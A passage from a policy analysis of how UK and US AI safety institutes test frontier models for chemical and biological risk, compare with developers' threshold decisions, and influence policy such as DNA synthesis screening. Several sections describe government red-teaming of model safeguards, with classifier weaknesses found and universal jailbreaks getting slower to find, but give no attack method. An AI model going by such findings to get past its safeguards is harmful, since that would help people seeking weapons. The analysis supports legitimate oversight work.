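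Secrecy also weakens the public check on developers. Anthropic and OpenAI saw the institutes' initial findings on Sonnet and o1 before releasing the models, but the public has never seen the British biology results. If UK AISI thought a model was more dangerous than its developer did, the disagreement could stay private.

People outside government also have to prepare for these risks. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA, for example, might want to know whether novices can now get further than they could a year ago. UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks, which supports the argument for warning ministers and officials privately, since they can act on the warning. But in the same report it says that "governments, industry, civil society, and the public need clear, evidence-based insights".

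The third complaint is that selective publication can mislead readers even when every published result is true. Suppose an institute runs 20 tests, and models beat the experts on 12 of them. Readers would see the models win every time if it published only five of those 12, and lose every time if it published only five of the other eight.

UK AISI says that the protocol tasks in the Trends report are representative of its full suite, but outsiders cannot check this. Any bias could go in either direction. The institute may hold back its most alarming results because they are the most hazardous, which would make the published picture too mild. But it also has an interest in showing that its subject is important, which gives it a reason to publish striking results.

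### Ways to disclose more without publishing the tests

The institutes could wait a year or two before publishing scores for named models, by which time better models would have overtaken most of them. In 2024 they published the joint reports four weeks after Sonnet's release and about two weeks after o1's. With the longer delay, UK AISI could now publish its biology results for both models.

Delaying publication works best for closed models because their developers can withdraw them. Old open-weight models remain available, though by the time the findings are published, a malicious user would probably have stronger models to choose from. Software security researchers similarly report a flaw to the manufacturer and wait for a repair before publishing the details. In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far this practice could apply to AI safeguards.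 An AI developer can't repair a capability in the same way, but it can use the delay to strengthen its safeguards.

Publishing ranges would also help. The best model's score of about 61% on the biology questions has a standard error of up to 3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 67%. UK AISI could report the score as "between 55% and 67%" and lose almost no reliable information. Ranges would stop companies from advertising one- or two-point leads that the test can't support. A malicious user could still identify the strongest model if its range were clearly above the others.

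Outside scientists with security clearance could read the tasks and complete results, which the public can't see, and then state publicly whether the published summary was fair. UK AISI already works with outsiders on sensitive subjects, and SecureBio researchers co-authored both October 2026 studies. A reviewer would need more independence than a co-author, including the freedom to publish a disagreement. Suitable reviewers may be hard to find because many specialists in this small field have worked with the institutes or the developers.

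UK AISI could also publish its conclusions about a model without publishing the test tasks. For instance, it could say that a named model gives novices substantial help with planning laboratory work, and state its confidence in that finding. The institute already compares models with developers' thresholds in private. It has also published a template for part of a cyber security *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The template shows how to argue that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. A biological version could give the reasoning behind a conclusion while leaving out the sensitive evidence.

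Readers could mistake a finding of "no substantial help" for permission to release the model. US AISI and UK AISI tried to prevent this in 2024 by stating that their results did not indicate whether a model was safe or appropriate for release. If an institute publishes only its verdict, the public also has to trust the institute, so the verdict would be more persuasive if independent reviewers had seen the evidence.

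A public register would address selective release with little risk to security. It would list each model an institute had tested, the subject, the kind of test and the date, and state whether the results were public, delayed or permanently withheld. It would show, for example, how many of CAISI's unpublished evaluations concerned chemistry or biology. The institutes could protect developers' plans by adding each model only after its release.

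## Do the institutes and the developers reach the same conclusions?

The developers and the US institute both published biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The US institute's results are compatible with the developers' decisions but don't confirm them, because neither institute said whether the models had reached a developer's threshold. For Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and the main releases of 2026, the institutes have published no conclusions about chemical or biological weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether the institutes agreed with the developers.

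### What the thresholds mean

Each developer sets the capability thresholds that require stronger safeguards under its safety policy. It also tests its own models and decides whether they have reached those thresholds.

In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework policy had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. The blog Planned Obsolescence quotes the definitions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A model was "medium" if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help with creating a known threat. It was "high" if its help enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create one. According to OpenAI's o1 system card (2024), the company could release a model only if it was rated medium or lower with safeguards in place.

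Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties its thresholds to sets of protections called AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. ASL-3 requires stronger defences than ASL-2 against model theft and against misuse, mainly for CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says the concern behind ASL-3 is that a model could help people with basic backgrounds in science and technology with such weapons.

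The two companies' levels do not match one for one. OpenAI's medium level was about experts, while ASL-3 is about people with basic training, which makes it much closer to OpenAI's high level. Each company had decided that its model did not reach the level concerned with people who have only basic training, so the "medium" rating for o1 was no more worrying than "ASL-3 not required" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

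### Why a test score does not settle the decision

A test score measures how a model did on particular questions, but a developer deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold must judge what certain people could do with it and how much doubt to accept.

A simple rule shows the effect of doubt. A company should add stronger protections if

p × L > C,

where p is the probability that the model has reached the threshold, L is the expected harm from releasing such a model with ordinary protections, and C is the cost of the stronger ones. If L is 50 times C, the protections are worthwhile as soon as p exceeds 2%. Suppose an institute and a company both put p at 10%. The institute could report that the model has probably not reached the threshold, and the company could still be right to act as if it had.

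Low scores are also easier to interpret than high ones. Planned Obsolescence argues that a test supports the conclusion that a model can't help novices only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. Someone who doesn't know what yeast does probably couldn't coach a beginner through a first loaf, but someone who does know might still be a poor coach. As models improve, their scores stop ruling out danger well before they are enough to show that a model is dangerous.

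In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI measured models' capabilities but did not judge the size or probability of the risk, which they wrote would require considering a range of factors they had not covered. They compared models only to help interpret the results, and said these comparisons "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities".

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, published with the upgraded Sonnet in October 2024, concluded that the model "does not require ASL-3 safeguards at this time". Anthropic had run automated tests of CBRN knowledge, asked people to probe the model by hand, and assessed how much it improved the performance of non-experts. Sonnet did better than earlier models on both knowledge and skills, but the addendum gives no scores for these tests.

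Sonnet could also operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, which was new for Anthropic's models. The company considered whether this changed the CBRN risk and decided that the ability was unlikely to raise extreme risk much unless the model also did well enough on tests of knowledge and skill.

The addendum states that US AISI and UK AISI carried out "joint pre-deployment testing" of the model. It does not report what they found in biology or whether their findings affected the decision.

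The published US results fit Anthropic's decision, since Sonnet scored below experts on most of the biology questions. A model that makes more mistakes than specialists when it plans cloning work or corrects a protocol is less likely to help a beginner avoid those mistakes. But this support is modest, because the US tests involved no novices and no knowledge specific to weapons, while Anthropic looked at both non-experts and CBRN knowledge.

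The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* found the American results much more worrying, but it considered the model's biology skills and its weak safeguards together. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision depended on what the model could do, not on how easily a user could get past its refusals. The Center could therefore be right about the safeguards without Anthropic being wrong about the threshold.

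### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI rated o1 "medium" for chemical and biological threats, the same rating as o1-preview. It found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also said that its models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", because this takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace.

The system card says that the American and British institutes tested a version of o1 before release, but it describes their tests as "not included in this report" and gives no reason. The institutes published their own report 13 days after o1's release. Timing may not fully explain the omission, because the card includes findings from METR, whose full report was also still to come. The institutes may have wanted to publish their results themselves.

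OpenAI's tests covered more ground than the published American ones.

| OpenAI's test | o1's result | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers about biological threats | Judges preferred its answer for accuracy in 75% of comparisons | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting | Between 57% and 80% | Above the median expert, but not above the experts' consensus |
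| BioLP-Bench, on errors in protocols | 33% to 34% | Slightly below the average of 38.4% |
| ProtocolQA with the answer choices removed | Below 42% | Below the median expert |

Biologists with PhDs compared o1's written answers with experts' answers, rather than only marking them right or wrong. They preferred o1's answers for clarity (69%) and ease of carrying out the procedure (80%). This was a demanding comparison because the human answers came from the three highest-scoring experts' responses. OpenAI used a version of o1 without its final safety training because the released version refused some of the questions.

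In another test, six biologists used o1 for a week while answering questions of this kind. All six said it was significantly more useful than the internet alone, and two said it gave them valuable information they would not have found online. They also noticed that it sometimes made up details.

US AISI's results agree with the lower half of the table. It also found o1 weaker than experts at practical questions about laboratory work, including the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. But the "medium" rating was about planning help for experts, and US AISI published no comparable test, so its results do not show whether it would have given o1 the same rating.

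OpenAI and US AISI differed most clearly in how sure they were. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that US AISI remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk, partly because US AISI had no laboratory studies showing uplift. OpenAI included no such study in its system card either, but it stated flatly that o1 could not enable a non-expert to create a biological threat.

### Did OpenAI's tests rule out help for novices?

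Planned Obsolescence had already challenged this conclusion for o1-preview. OpenAI relied on three multiple-choice tests as substitutes for a laboratory study, which it was still developing with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The blog argued that o1-preview did not clearly fail them:

- On ProtocolQA, the final version scored 81%, while experts with internet access had scored about 79%.
- On the test of unwritten knowledge, a near-final version scored 69%, but OpenAI did not report an expert score.
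- On CloningScenarios, a near-final version scored 39%, well below the experts' 60%. The experts could use specialised software, and the model could not.

The distinction mattered because OpenAI had not promised any special protections before release at the medium level, but a "high" rating would have required it to reduce the risk first.

The o1 card addressed some of the criticism. It added the missing expert scores for the test of unwritten knowledge and replaced the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA with the harder one, on which every model scored below the experts. But the new expert scores showed that o1 outscored the median expert on unwritten knowledge, and o1 was only 4 or 5 percentage points behind the experts on BioLP-Bench. By the blog's standard, o1 clearly failed at most one or two of the relevant tests. OpenAI's rating was plausible, but the tests did not justify such a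 firm statement about non-experts.

Later evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion better than its reasoning. The Active Site trial found no significant benefit from newer models on its core laboratory tasks, but many novices in both groups learned basic skills without a teacher. Similarly, Anthropic's 2024 pilot with eight people found no uplift from Claude, but everyone, including those without a model, did surprisingly well on the fairly basic tasks. The need for hands-on skill may therefore be a weaker barrier than OpenAI assumed, and o1's wrong or incomplete advice may have mattered more.

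### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model needed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) says the company could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" and describes the measures as precautionary and provisional. The company did rule out a need for ASL-4, the next level. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* adds that the company's policy allows it to apply a higher standard when it is unsure whether a model needs one.

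Anthropic gave several reasons for its doubt. Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on tasks related to acquiring viruses, behaved more worryingly when experts probed it, and used tools more effectively. Several outside testers also told the company that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic does not name these testers in that passage, so their comments are not evidence of what the institutes thought.

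The company also measured how much Claude helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans and counted critical failures. According to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), plans written with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those written with only the internet. If the grading scale ran from 0% to 100%, the internet-only group must have averaged less than 40%, because 2.53 times 40% is more than 100%.

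UK AISI later found that models also helped non-experts, who had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol when they used one. This result can't be ranked against the developer's, because the developer compared average marks for a plan, while UK AISI compared the odds of passing a threshold. Still, the studies had similar designs, and both found that models substantially helped non-experts with written tasks. This is the closest the developers and institutes have come to publishing the same finding about uplift.

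The government's part in the decision on Opus 4 is less clear. Techzim reports that the two institutes jointly tested the model before release as part of the assessment behind the decision. In the system card's account of the decision, Anthropic expects that "government partners will help validate our security measures", which concerns protections rather than the model's knowledge of biology. According to the card, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision after one internal team wrote a report on the model's capabilities and another criticised the report.

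Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the institutes' work on protections more fully. Before Anthropic released Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The testers found a range of weaknesses, which Anthropic used to improve the filters.

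In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had "benefited immensely" from the institutes' insights and testing before release. It added that governments know more than companies about the plans and intentions of people who might cause harm. This suggests that the institutes gave Anthropic useful information about threats. But neither institute has published a chemical or biological result for Opus 4, so outsiders can't tell whether the institutes thought the model had reached the threshold, or whether their findings made Anthropic more cautious.

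### ChatGPT agent and the releases of 2026

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer for its user, as "high" for chemical and biological risk. CyberScoop reported on the British institute's tests of the agent's safeguards. Those tests do not show whether the institute agreed with the rating, because testers can look for ways past a model's protections without judging how much harm its answers could do.

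| Model | Developer's decision | Government testing described by the developer or the press | Institutes' published biology results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ASL-3 not required | Joint tests before release | Below experts on most US question sets |
| o1 | Medium | Joint tests before release, left out of the system card | Below experts on most US question sets |
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 as a precaution | Joint tests before release, and tests of classifiers | None |
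| ChatGPT agent | High | British tests of safeguards | None |

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one higher than the other. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. The institutes have not published their view of either decision. This makes it harder for outsiders to assess the decision about the higher threshold, which matters more because a mistake there would leave the model with too little protection.

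Developers also sometimes decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold by comparing it with another model. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) decided that the model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, because it scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This reasoning works only if the stronger model is below the threshold and the tests cover the abilities that matter. If a company reasoned this way about biology, misjudging the stronger model could lead it to misjudge every weaker one, so a government test of the strongest model would be especially valuable.

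British testers had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, so any government assessment of the model before its release would have had to come from the US.

The fullest public account of GPT-5.6 Sol's biological capability from outside OpenAI comes from SecureBio, a private tester. SecureBio found the model very capable and judged that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use work, though the experts still had to supply judgement that the model lacked. UK AISI and SecureBio also tested whether the model could rebuild biological software. Neither result is a government decision about OpenAI's thresholds. UK AISI's published findings on GPT-6 Astra concern simulated cyber attacks, so they don't show how the institute would rate that model in biology.

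### Differences in the models tested

The institutes and the developers often tested different versions of a model. The o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. OpenAI reports that it made the model better at following formats and instructions between the near-final version and the release, which may have fixed some of these problems. METR, which also tested an early version, estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model had used the tools incorrectly. The released model may therefore have been better at using tools than the one the institutes tested.

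OpenAI ran its own threshold tests on the near-final version and decided that the results still applied to the release. It also warned that its tests should be treated as a lower bound on the risk. The institutes similarly warned that users would probably find better techniques.

For Opus 4, Anthropic tested several snapshots from different points in training, including some without safeguards, and compiled all the scores into a report for its decision-makers. This is cautious because the decision-makers could see the best result from any version, but the best of several scores tends to be higher than the score of a single version. Suppose five snapshots would each average 50% over many tests, and chance typically moves each score by 4 percentage points. The highest of the five scores will average about 55%, but an institute that tested only one snapshot with the same questions would score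 it at 50% on average.

### Differences in the tests

ProtocolQA is the clearest example of conflicting results on nearly the same test. Planned Obsolescence quotes scores of 81% for o1-preview and 79% for experts. A few months later, US AISI found that the newer o1 scored below the experts on the multiple-choice questions.

Chance could explain part of this. With 108 questions, the standard error of a score of 81% is

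√(0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 108) ≈ 3.8 percentage points,

so OpenAI's result is compatible with a true score a little below the experts'. US AISI also credited the experts with random guesses on the questions they had skipped, which raised the score that o1 had to match. Different prompts and model versions may account for the rest. The safest reading is that OpenAI's models were close to the experts when they could see the answer choices and further behind when they could not.

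When the institutes and the developers agree, they may be relying on the same evidence. OpenAI used ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios, which are both part of LAB-Bench, and Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 included another selection from the benchmark. If LAB-Bench doesn't test an ability that matters for misuse, a developer and an institute that both rely on it will miss that ability. The developers also saw the institutes' initial findings on Sonnet and o1 before releasing the models, so their conclusions were not necessarily independent.

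### Differences in the threat and the threshold

The same test result can be reassuring about one kind of user and worrying about another. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts with planning but could not make a novice capable of creating a threat. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision was about people with basic training. US AISI's questions measured practical research skills without specifying who would use the model or what else they would know. If a model scores lower than experts, it would probably give a novice some bad advice, but the score is little evidence of how much the model would help a trained scientist who can recognise and correct the errors.

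The relevant comparison with experts can also depend on the threat being assessed. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, within a year, Claude had gone from scoring below world-class experts on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test to scoring comfortably above them. Those experts answered questions in their own specialities, whereas UK AISI's biology experts answered questions from across biology. Beating specialists in their own field is stronger evidence that a model could help an expert, but neither comparison shows what a novice would do with the answers.

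The last difference is in the standard of proof. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the danger. OpenAI kept o1 at medium because it believed the model could not replace laboratory skills. If OpenAI had applied Anthropic's later standard to o1, the mixed results on unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting would have made a higher rating easier to defend. A company can reach a different decision by changing how much doubt it accepts, so a higher rating would not necessarily have meant that o1 was as dangerous as Opus 4.

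UK AISI also assesses systems "relative to labs' own risk thresholds", but it has not published its conclusions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it agreed with every decision described here or privately persuaded a company to strengthen a model's protections.

### Agreement on safeguards

UK AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, although the best-defended systems took far more effort to get past. The developers have been more open about the institutes' role in testing safeguards than about their role in threshold decisions, and Anthropic credits government testers with finding faults in its filters.

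Some of Anthropic's own results look better than this. When Anthropic repeated its simple harmful biology requests, it found that the ASL-3 safeguards blocked every harmful answer Opus 4 had previously given. This does not contradict the British finding, because Anthropic used single, plainly worded requests, while UK AISI's specialists searched for weaknesses. Anthropic's result is a reasonable guide to what happens when someone simply asks for dangerous help, and UK AISI's is a reasonable guide to what a skilled and persistent attacker might achieve.

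## How have the findings been used in UK and US policy?

Good evidence indicates that the institutes' tests led an AI company to strengthen its safeguards against biological misuse, but there is no comparable public evidence that a chemical or biological finding changed a law, regulation or spending decision in either country. Both governments have given the institutes work in this field, and the UK government has cited the Trends report's results, but neither of these actions shows that a finding changed what either government thought.

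### Three kinds of use

Governments and companies can use the institutes' work in three ways:

- They can *cite a finding*, for example in a press release or a policy paper.
- They can *give the institute a role*, such as running a test or writing guidance.
- They can *change a decision* because of a finding.

To show that a finding changed a decision, one has to show that the decision-makers had it in time and would otherwise have decided differently. A minister may cite a finding to support a plan she had already chosen, and a government may ask an institute to test for biological risk because it was worried about the subject before the institute had found anything.

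Outsiders can often check whether a policy changed soon after a finding was published, but they can rarely check what would have happened without the finding. The change may have been planned for months. The case that the finding influenced the policy is much stronger if the policymakers say it persuaded them and explain what they changed.

### The Trends report in British policy

The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the factsheet that accompanied the Trends report, says the government planned to use the report to inform policy decisions, guide its work with developers and keep up with changing risks. The government also expected the institute's findings to help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". The factsheet came out on the same day as the report, so it can only show how the government intended to use the findings.

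The UK government's press release that day adds that the report "is not intended to make policy recommendations". The report does end with some general needs, but these are not specific proposals for legislation. The trade body techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists them as safeguards that keep pace with capabilities, rigorous independent testing, and cooperation between government, industry and universities.

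The press release is the clearest official citation of the chemical and biological results, which it includes among the headline findings, along with the claim about non-experts doing laboratory work that had been out of their reach. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke in his own statement about working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities, but did not mention chemistry or biology.

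In July 2026 the UK government mentioned the Trends report again, in its annual account of progress on the Biological Security Strategy, its plan for dealing with natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) lists the report among the year's achievements in preventing biological risks, but the entry includes none of its results. Elsewhere the government warns that new technology is giving people easier access to the skills and knowledge needed for high-risk research. UK AISI had reached a similar conclusion, but the government does not credit the institute, and it also points to cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory robots.

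The same paper gives UK AISI a role in the government's commitment to publish a second Trends report within 12 months. The report would "further assess the capabilities of frontier AI models in biology" and help inform policy on AI and biology. The commitment does not mention chemistry, and it was made by Keir Starmer's government, which Andy Burnham's has since replaced.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

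Biologists can order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. *Synthesis screening* means checking whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A chatbot can give someone a plan but not the physical material, so if models make good plans easier to get, controls on materials become more important. UK AISI's finding that models help non-experts write protocols therefore strengthens the case for screening, though the British rules are not necessarily based on it.

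The rules began as voluntary guidance, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). In it, DSIT asks companies to verify their customers' identities, check the sequences ordered, and report suspicious orders to the police. The guidance also covers makers of benchtop machines that let laboratories produce DNA themselves. In the introduction, DSIT names AI once, as an example of a technology that could add to the risks of engineering biology, along with easier access to DNA and the spread of expertise. It does not mention any of the institute's tests there.

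The timing also counts against a strong link. DSIT published the guidance in October 2024, 14 months before the Trends report, to meet a commitment in the 2023 Biological Security Strategy. Officials could have used UK AISI's first chem-bio results, which were published five months before the guidance, but the department had committed to preventing the misuse of engineering biology before those results existed.

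According to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), a member of the House of Lords asked in early 2026 what ministers thought of a cost-benefit analysis of screening by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Lord Vallance replied in February that DSIT had invited the think tank to present its analysis and was monitoring how many organisations followed the voluntary guidance. He did not mention AI or the institute, which had published its Trends report less than two months earlier.

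By July the government was deciding whether to make screening a legal duty. It planned to update its approach using feedback from the people affected and a survey on uptake of the guidance. DSIT and RAND Europe surveyed DNA providers on how they put screening into practice. Unlike a test of an AI model, such a survey can show whether a voluntary scheme is working.

In August, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that ministers were considering changes to the law. Laboratories would have to establish that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and universities with large collections of genome data. The story, which relied on unnamed sources, presented AI as a main reason for acting, but the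 only institute findings it included concerned hacking and other unsanctioned behaviour by models.

The institute's newer work could still affect these decisions. Its October 2026 study of protein models, published two months after the Bloomberg story, is relevant to the question about genome data because it suggests that keeping unpublished biological data private may protect better than filtering a model's training data. If ministers introduce a screening law, they might cite the institute's work in their published reasons for it.

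American screening policy is older still, and it began without any evidence from tests of language models. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the policy to 2002, when scientists built a virus by chemical synthesis and private organisations took the first steps against misuse. The federal government and industry then developed it in response to a series of events.

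AI has since become an argument for making gene synthesis screening compulsory. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every provider selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and attempts to beat the checks. Another bill would give NIST a role in DNA standards, but this would not be a use of the institute's findings about AI.

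In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to legally require screening and record-keeping that would allow orders to be traced. They wrote that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons could "meaningfully erode", according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. UK AISI had used similar language in a report six months earlier, but this is weak evidence that the report influenced the letter, because the companies had their own test results and SecureBio had also found models beating virologists.

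### No frontier AI bill

The British government had not gone beyond exploring legislation on AI and biology. In July 2026 it promised to "scope options to legislate" as soon as parliamentary time allowed, including on dual-use risks from "AI-enabled biological capabilities", but this did not commit ministers to introducing a law.

MPs called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in November, but at the start of December it was still a committee's proposal, and the government's own amendment concerned cyber security. If UK AISI found that a new model gave novices dangerous help, the government would therefore still depend mainly on persuading the developer to act. This makes the institute's private conversations with companies matter more in practice than its published reports, and makes its influence harder to trace.

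### American policy from 2024 to 2025

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 required US AISI and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to write a roadmap within 210 days for classified tests of whether AI models could create or worsen deliberate biological threats. They had to consult the Department of Defense (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024).

The roadmap was to cover the scope, scale and priority of the tests, and safeguards to stop anyone mistaking them for work on weapons. A laboratory that checks whether dangerous advice works may have to do many of the same things as a laboratory developing a weapon, and another country might not believe that the work was only a test.

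US AISI had published no biology results when Biden issued the memorandum, since its joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out almost four weeks later. Officials may have seen the results privately, because the institutes had already tested the model. The roadmap was due to the President's national security adviser within 210 days, by 22 May 2025, so the public may never learn whether the agencies finished it or what they did with it.

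President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned biosecurity testing to CAISI but did not cite any chemical or biological findings that either institute had published. The plan also called for investment in biosecurity and supported DNA screening.

The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommended that CAISI start with the outcomes that would do the most harm, identify the AI capabilities that could lead to them, and only then write tests for those capabilities. The centre warned that a less focused approach would be costly and could draw attention to lesser risks. Leading companies were already running many biological tests, so CAISI would add little by repeating them.

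### The American measures of 2026

In 2026 the White House set up new arrangements for testing models, which focus mainly on hacking. The table lists the measures since 2024 and what the institute was asked to do in chemistry and biology under each.

| Measure | Who tests or checks | Institute's chem-bio task |
|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Federal agencies, in classified settings | Help to write a roadmap for biological tests |
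| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | CAISI, among others | Biosecurity evaluations |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | National security officials | None in the new benchmark, which covers cyber |
| Voluntary testing framework, August 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies and outside auditors | None in the four commitments |

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. Under its testing provisions, officials create a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet its threshold, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based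 Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Developers who take part then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive them.

On that description, a model excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify for this early access. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements with developers. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the work.

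The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing AI models on 3 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes it as a test of hacking capabilities. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the government had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't rule out that the framework also covers chemical or biological capabilities, or tell whether earlier test results influenced any such section.

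In the White House accord of 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models during training and use. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) names cyber security, biosecurity and chemical threats among the areas to monitor. Each company also promised an internal team to check these controls, an independent outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to receive the findings.

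None of the four commitments gives CAISI a task. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, judged in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the commitments went little further than what leading developers were already doing. It also noted the accord's statement that it might "make sense to codify these steps" later. If Congress or an agency codified them, it would have to decide who sets the standard for a chemical or biological check, and CAISI would be an obvious candidate.

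On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, to coordinate federal AI policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due around 1 February 2027. Its first meeting, in late October, was about how existing laws could apply to AI. Government findings on AI's chemical and biological capabilities would belong in the report, but nobody had announced that it would include them.

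### A documented change: Anthropic's filters

The clearest example of test findings affecting a decision is the filters on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which Anthropic says it improved after both institutes found weaknesses in them before release. The UK government says more generally that developers use the UK institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

Anthropic received the findings while it could still act on them, and it has described both the tests and the improvements. It has a reason to describe the testers favorably, because a record of cooperation helps it earn governments' trust. But it also had to admit that its filters had faults, which makes its account more credible.

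The institutes looked for ways past the filters and did not measure how much biology the model knew. Anthropic made the decision, and no government rule required it. The company may also have found some of the same weaknesses without help, so the account doesn't show how much safer the institutes made the product.

The UK government makes a larger claim when it calls the increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak a "roughly 40-fold improvement" and describes its work with companies alongside that figure. The figure compares two systems, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the institute and how much the developers would have achieved anyway.

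A capability finding could have a bigger effect, for instance by leading a company to delay a release or conclude that its model had crossed a threshold. The institutes' tests may have influenced Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under ASL-3in this way, but neither Anthropic nor the institutes have documented it.

### An assumed link: the AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more, mostly in computing and access to their models. UK AISI's biology results may have led to the lab. The government's announcement, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*, warns that more capable AI "could lower barriers to harmful activity", which is close to UK AISI's conclusion.

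However, the announcement mentions UK AISI only as a model for how the lab will work, with staff from industry and universities and considerable independence. It does not cite any of the institute's findings. The lab's early tasks are to detect outbreaks sooner and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. These would be worth doing even if AI gave novices no help, because natural outbreaks are also a threat.

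The Trends report came out ten months before the announcement, so it could have influenced the decision. The institute's two studies of biological tools came out on 26 October, after the announcement, though officials may have seen drafts. Ministers had also heard warnings from scientists and AI companies, and they already had a Biological Security Strategy that called for better detection and treatments.

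With so many other reasons for founding the lab, the Trends report may have made little difference. Suppose the chance of the government founding it would have been 80% without the report and 90% with it, and that the report could only have made the lab more likely. These figures are invented, but they show the size of the problem. The probability that the report made the difference, given that the lab now exists, would be

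(90% − 80%) ÷ 90% ≈ 11%.

The same package included £120 million more for UK AISI's testing and research, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees the funding as part of a strategy of building specialist bodies outside government departments, so that Britain can act as an "honest broker" on AI despite trailing the US and China in building the most advanced models. The funding may also reflect ministers' satisfaction with the institute's past results.

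### When secrecy makes influence impossible to check

Nobody outside government can compare UK AISI's unpublished biology results for o1 with what companies and ministers did next. That comparison is possible for its published cyber security findings on Anthropic's Mythos model. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It released its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

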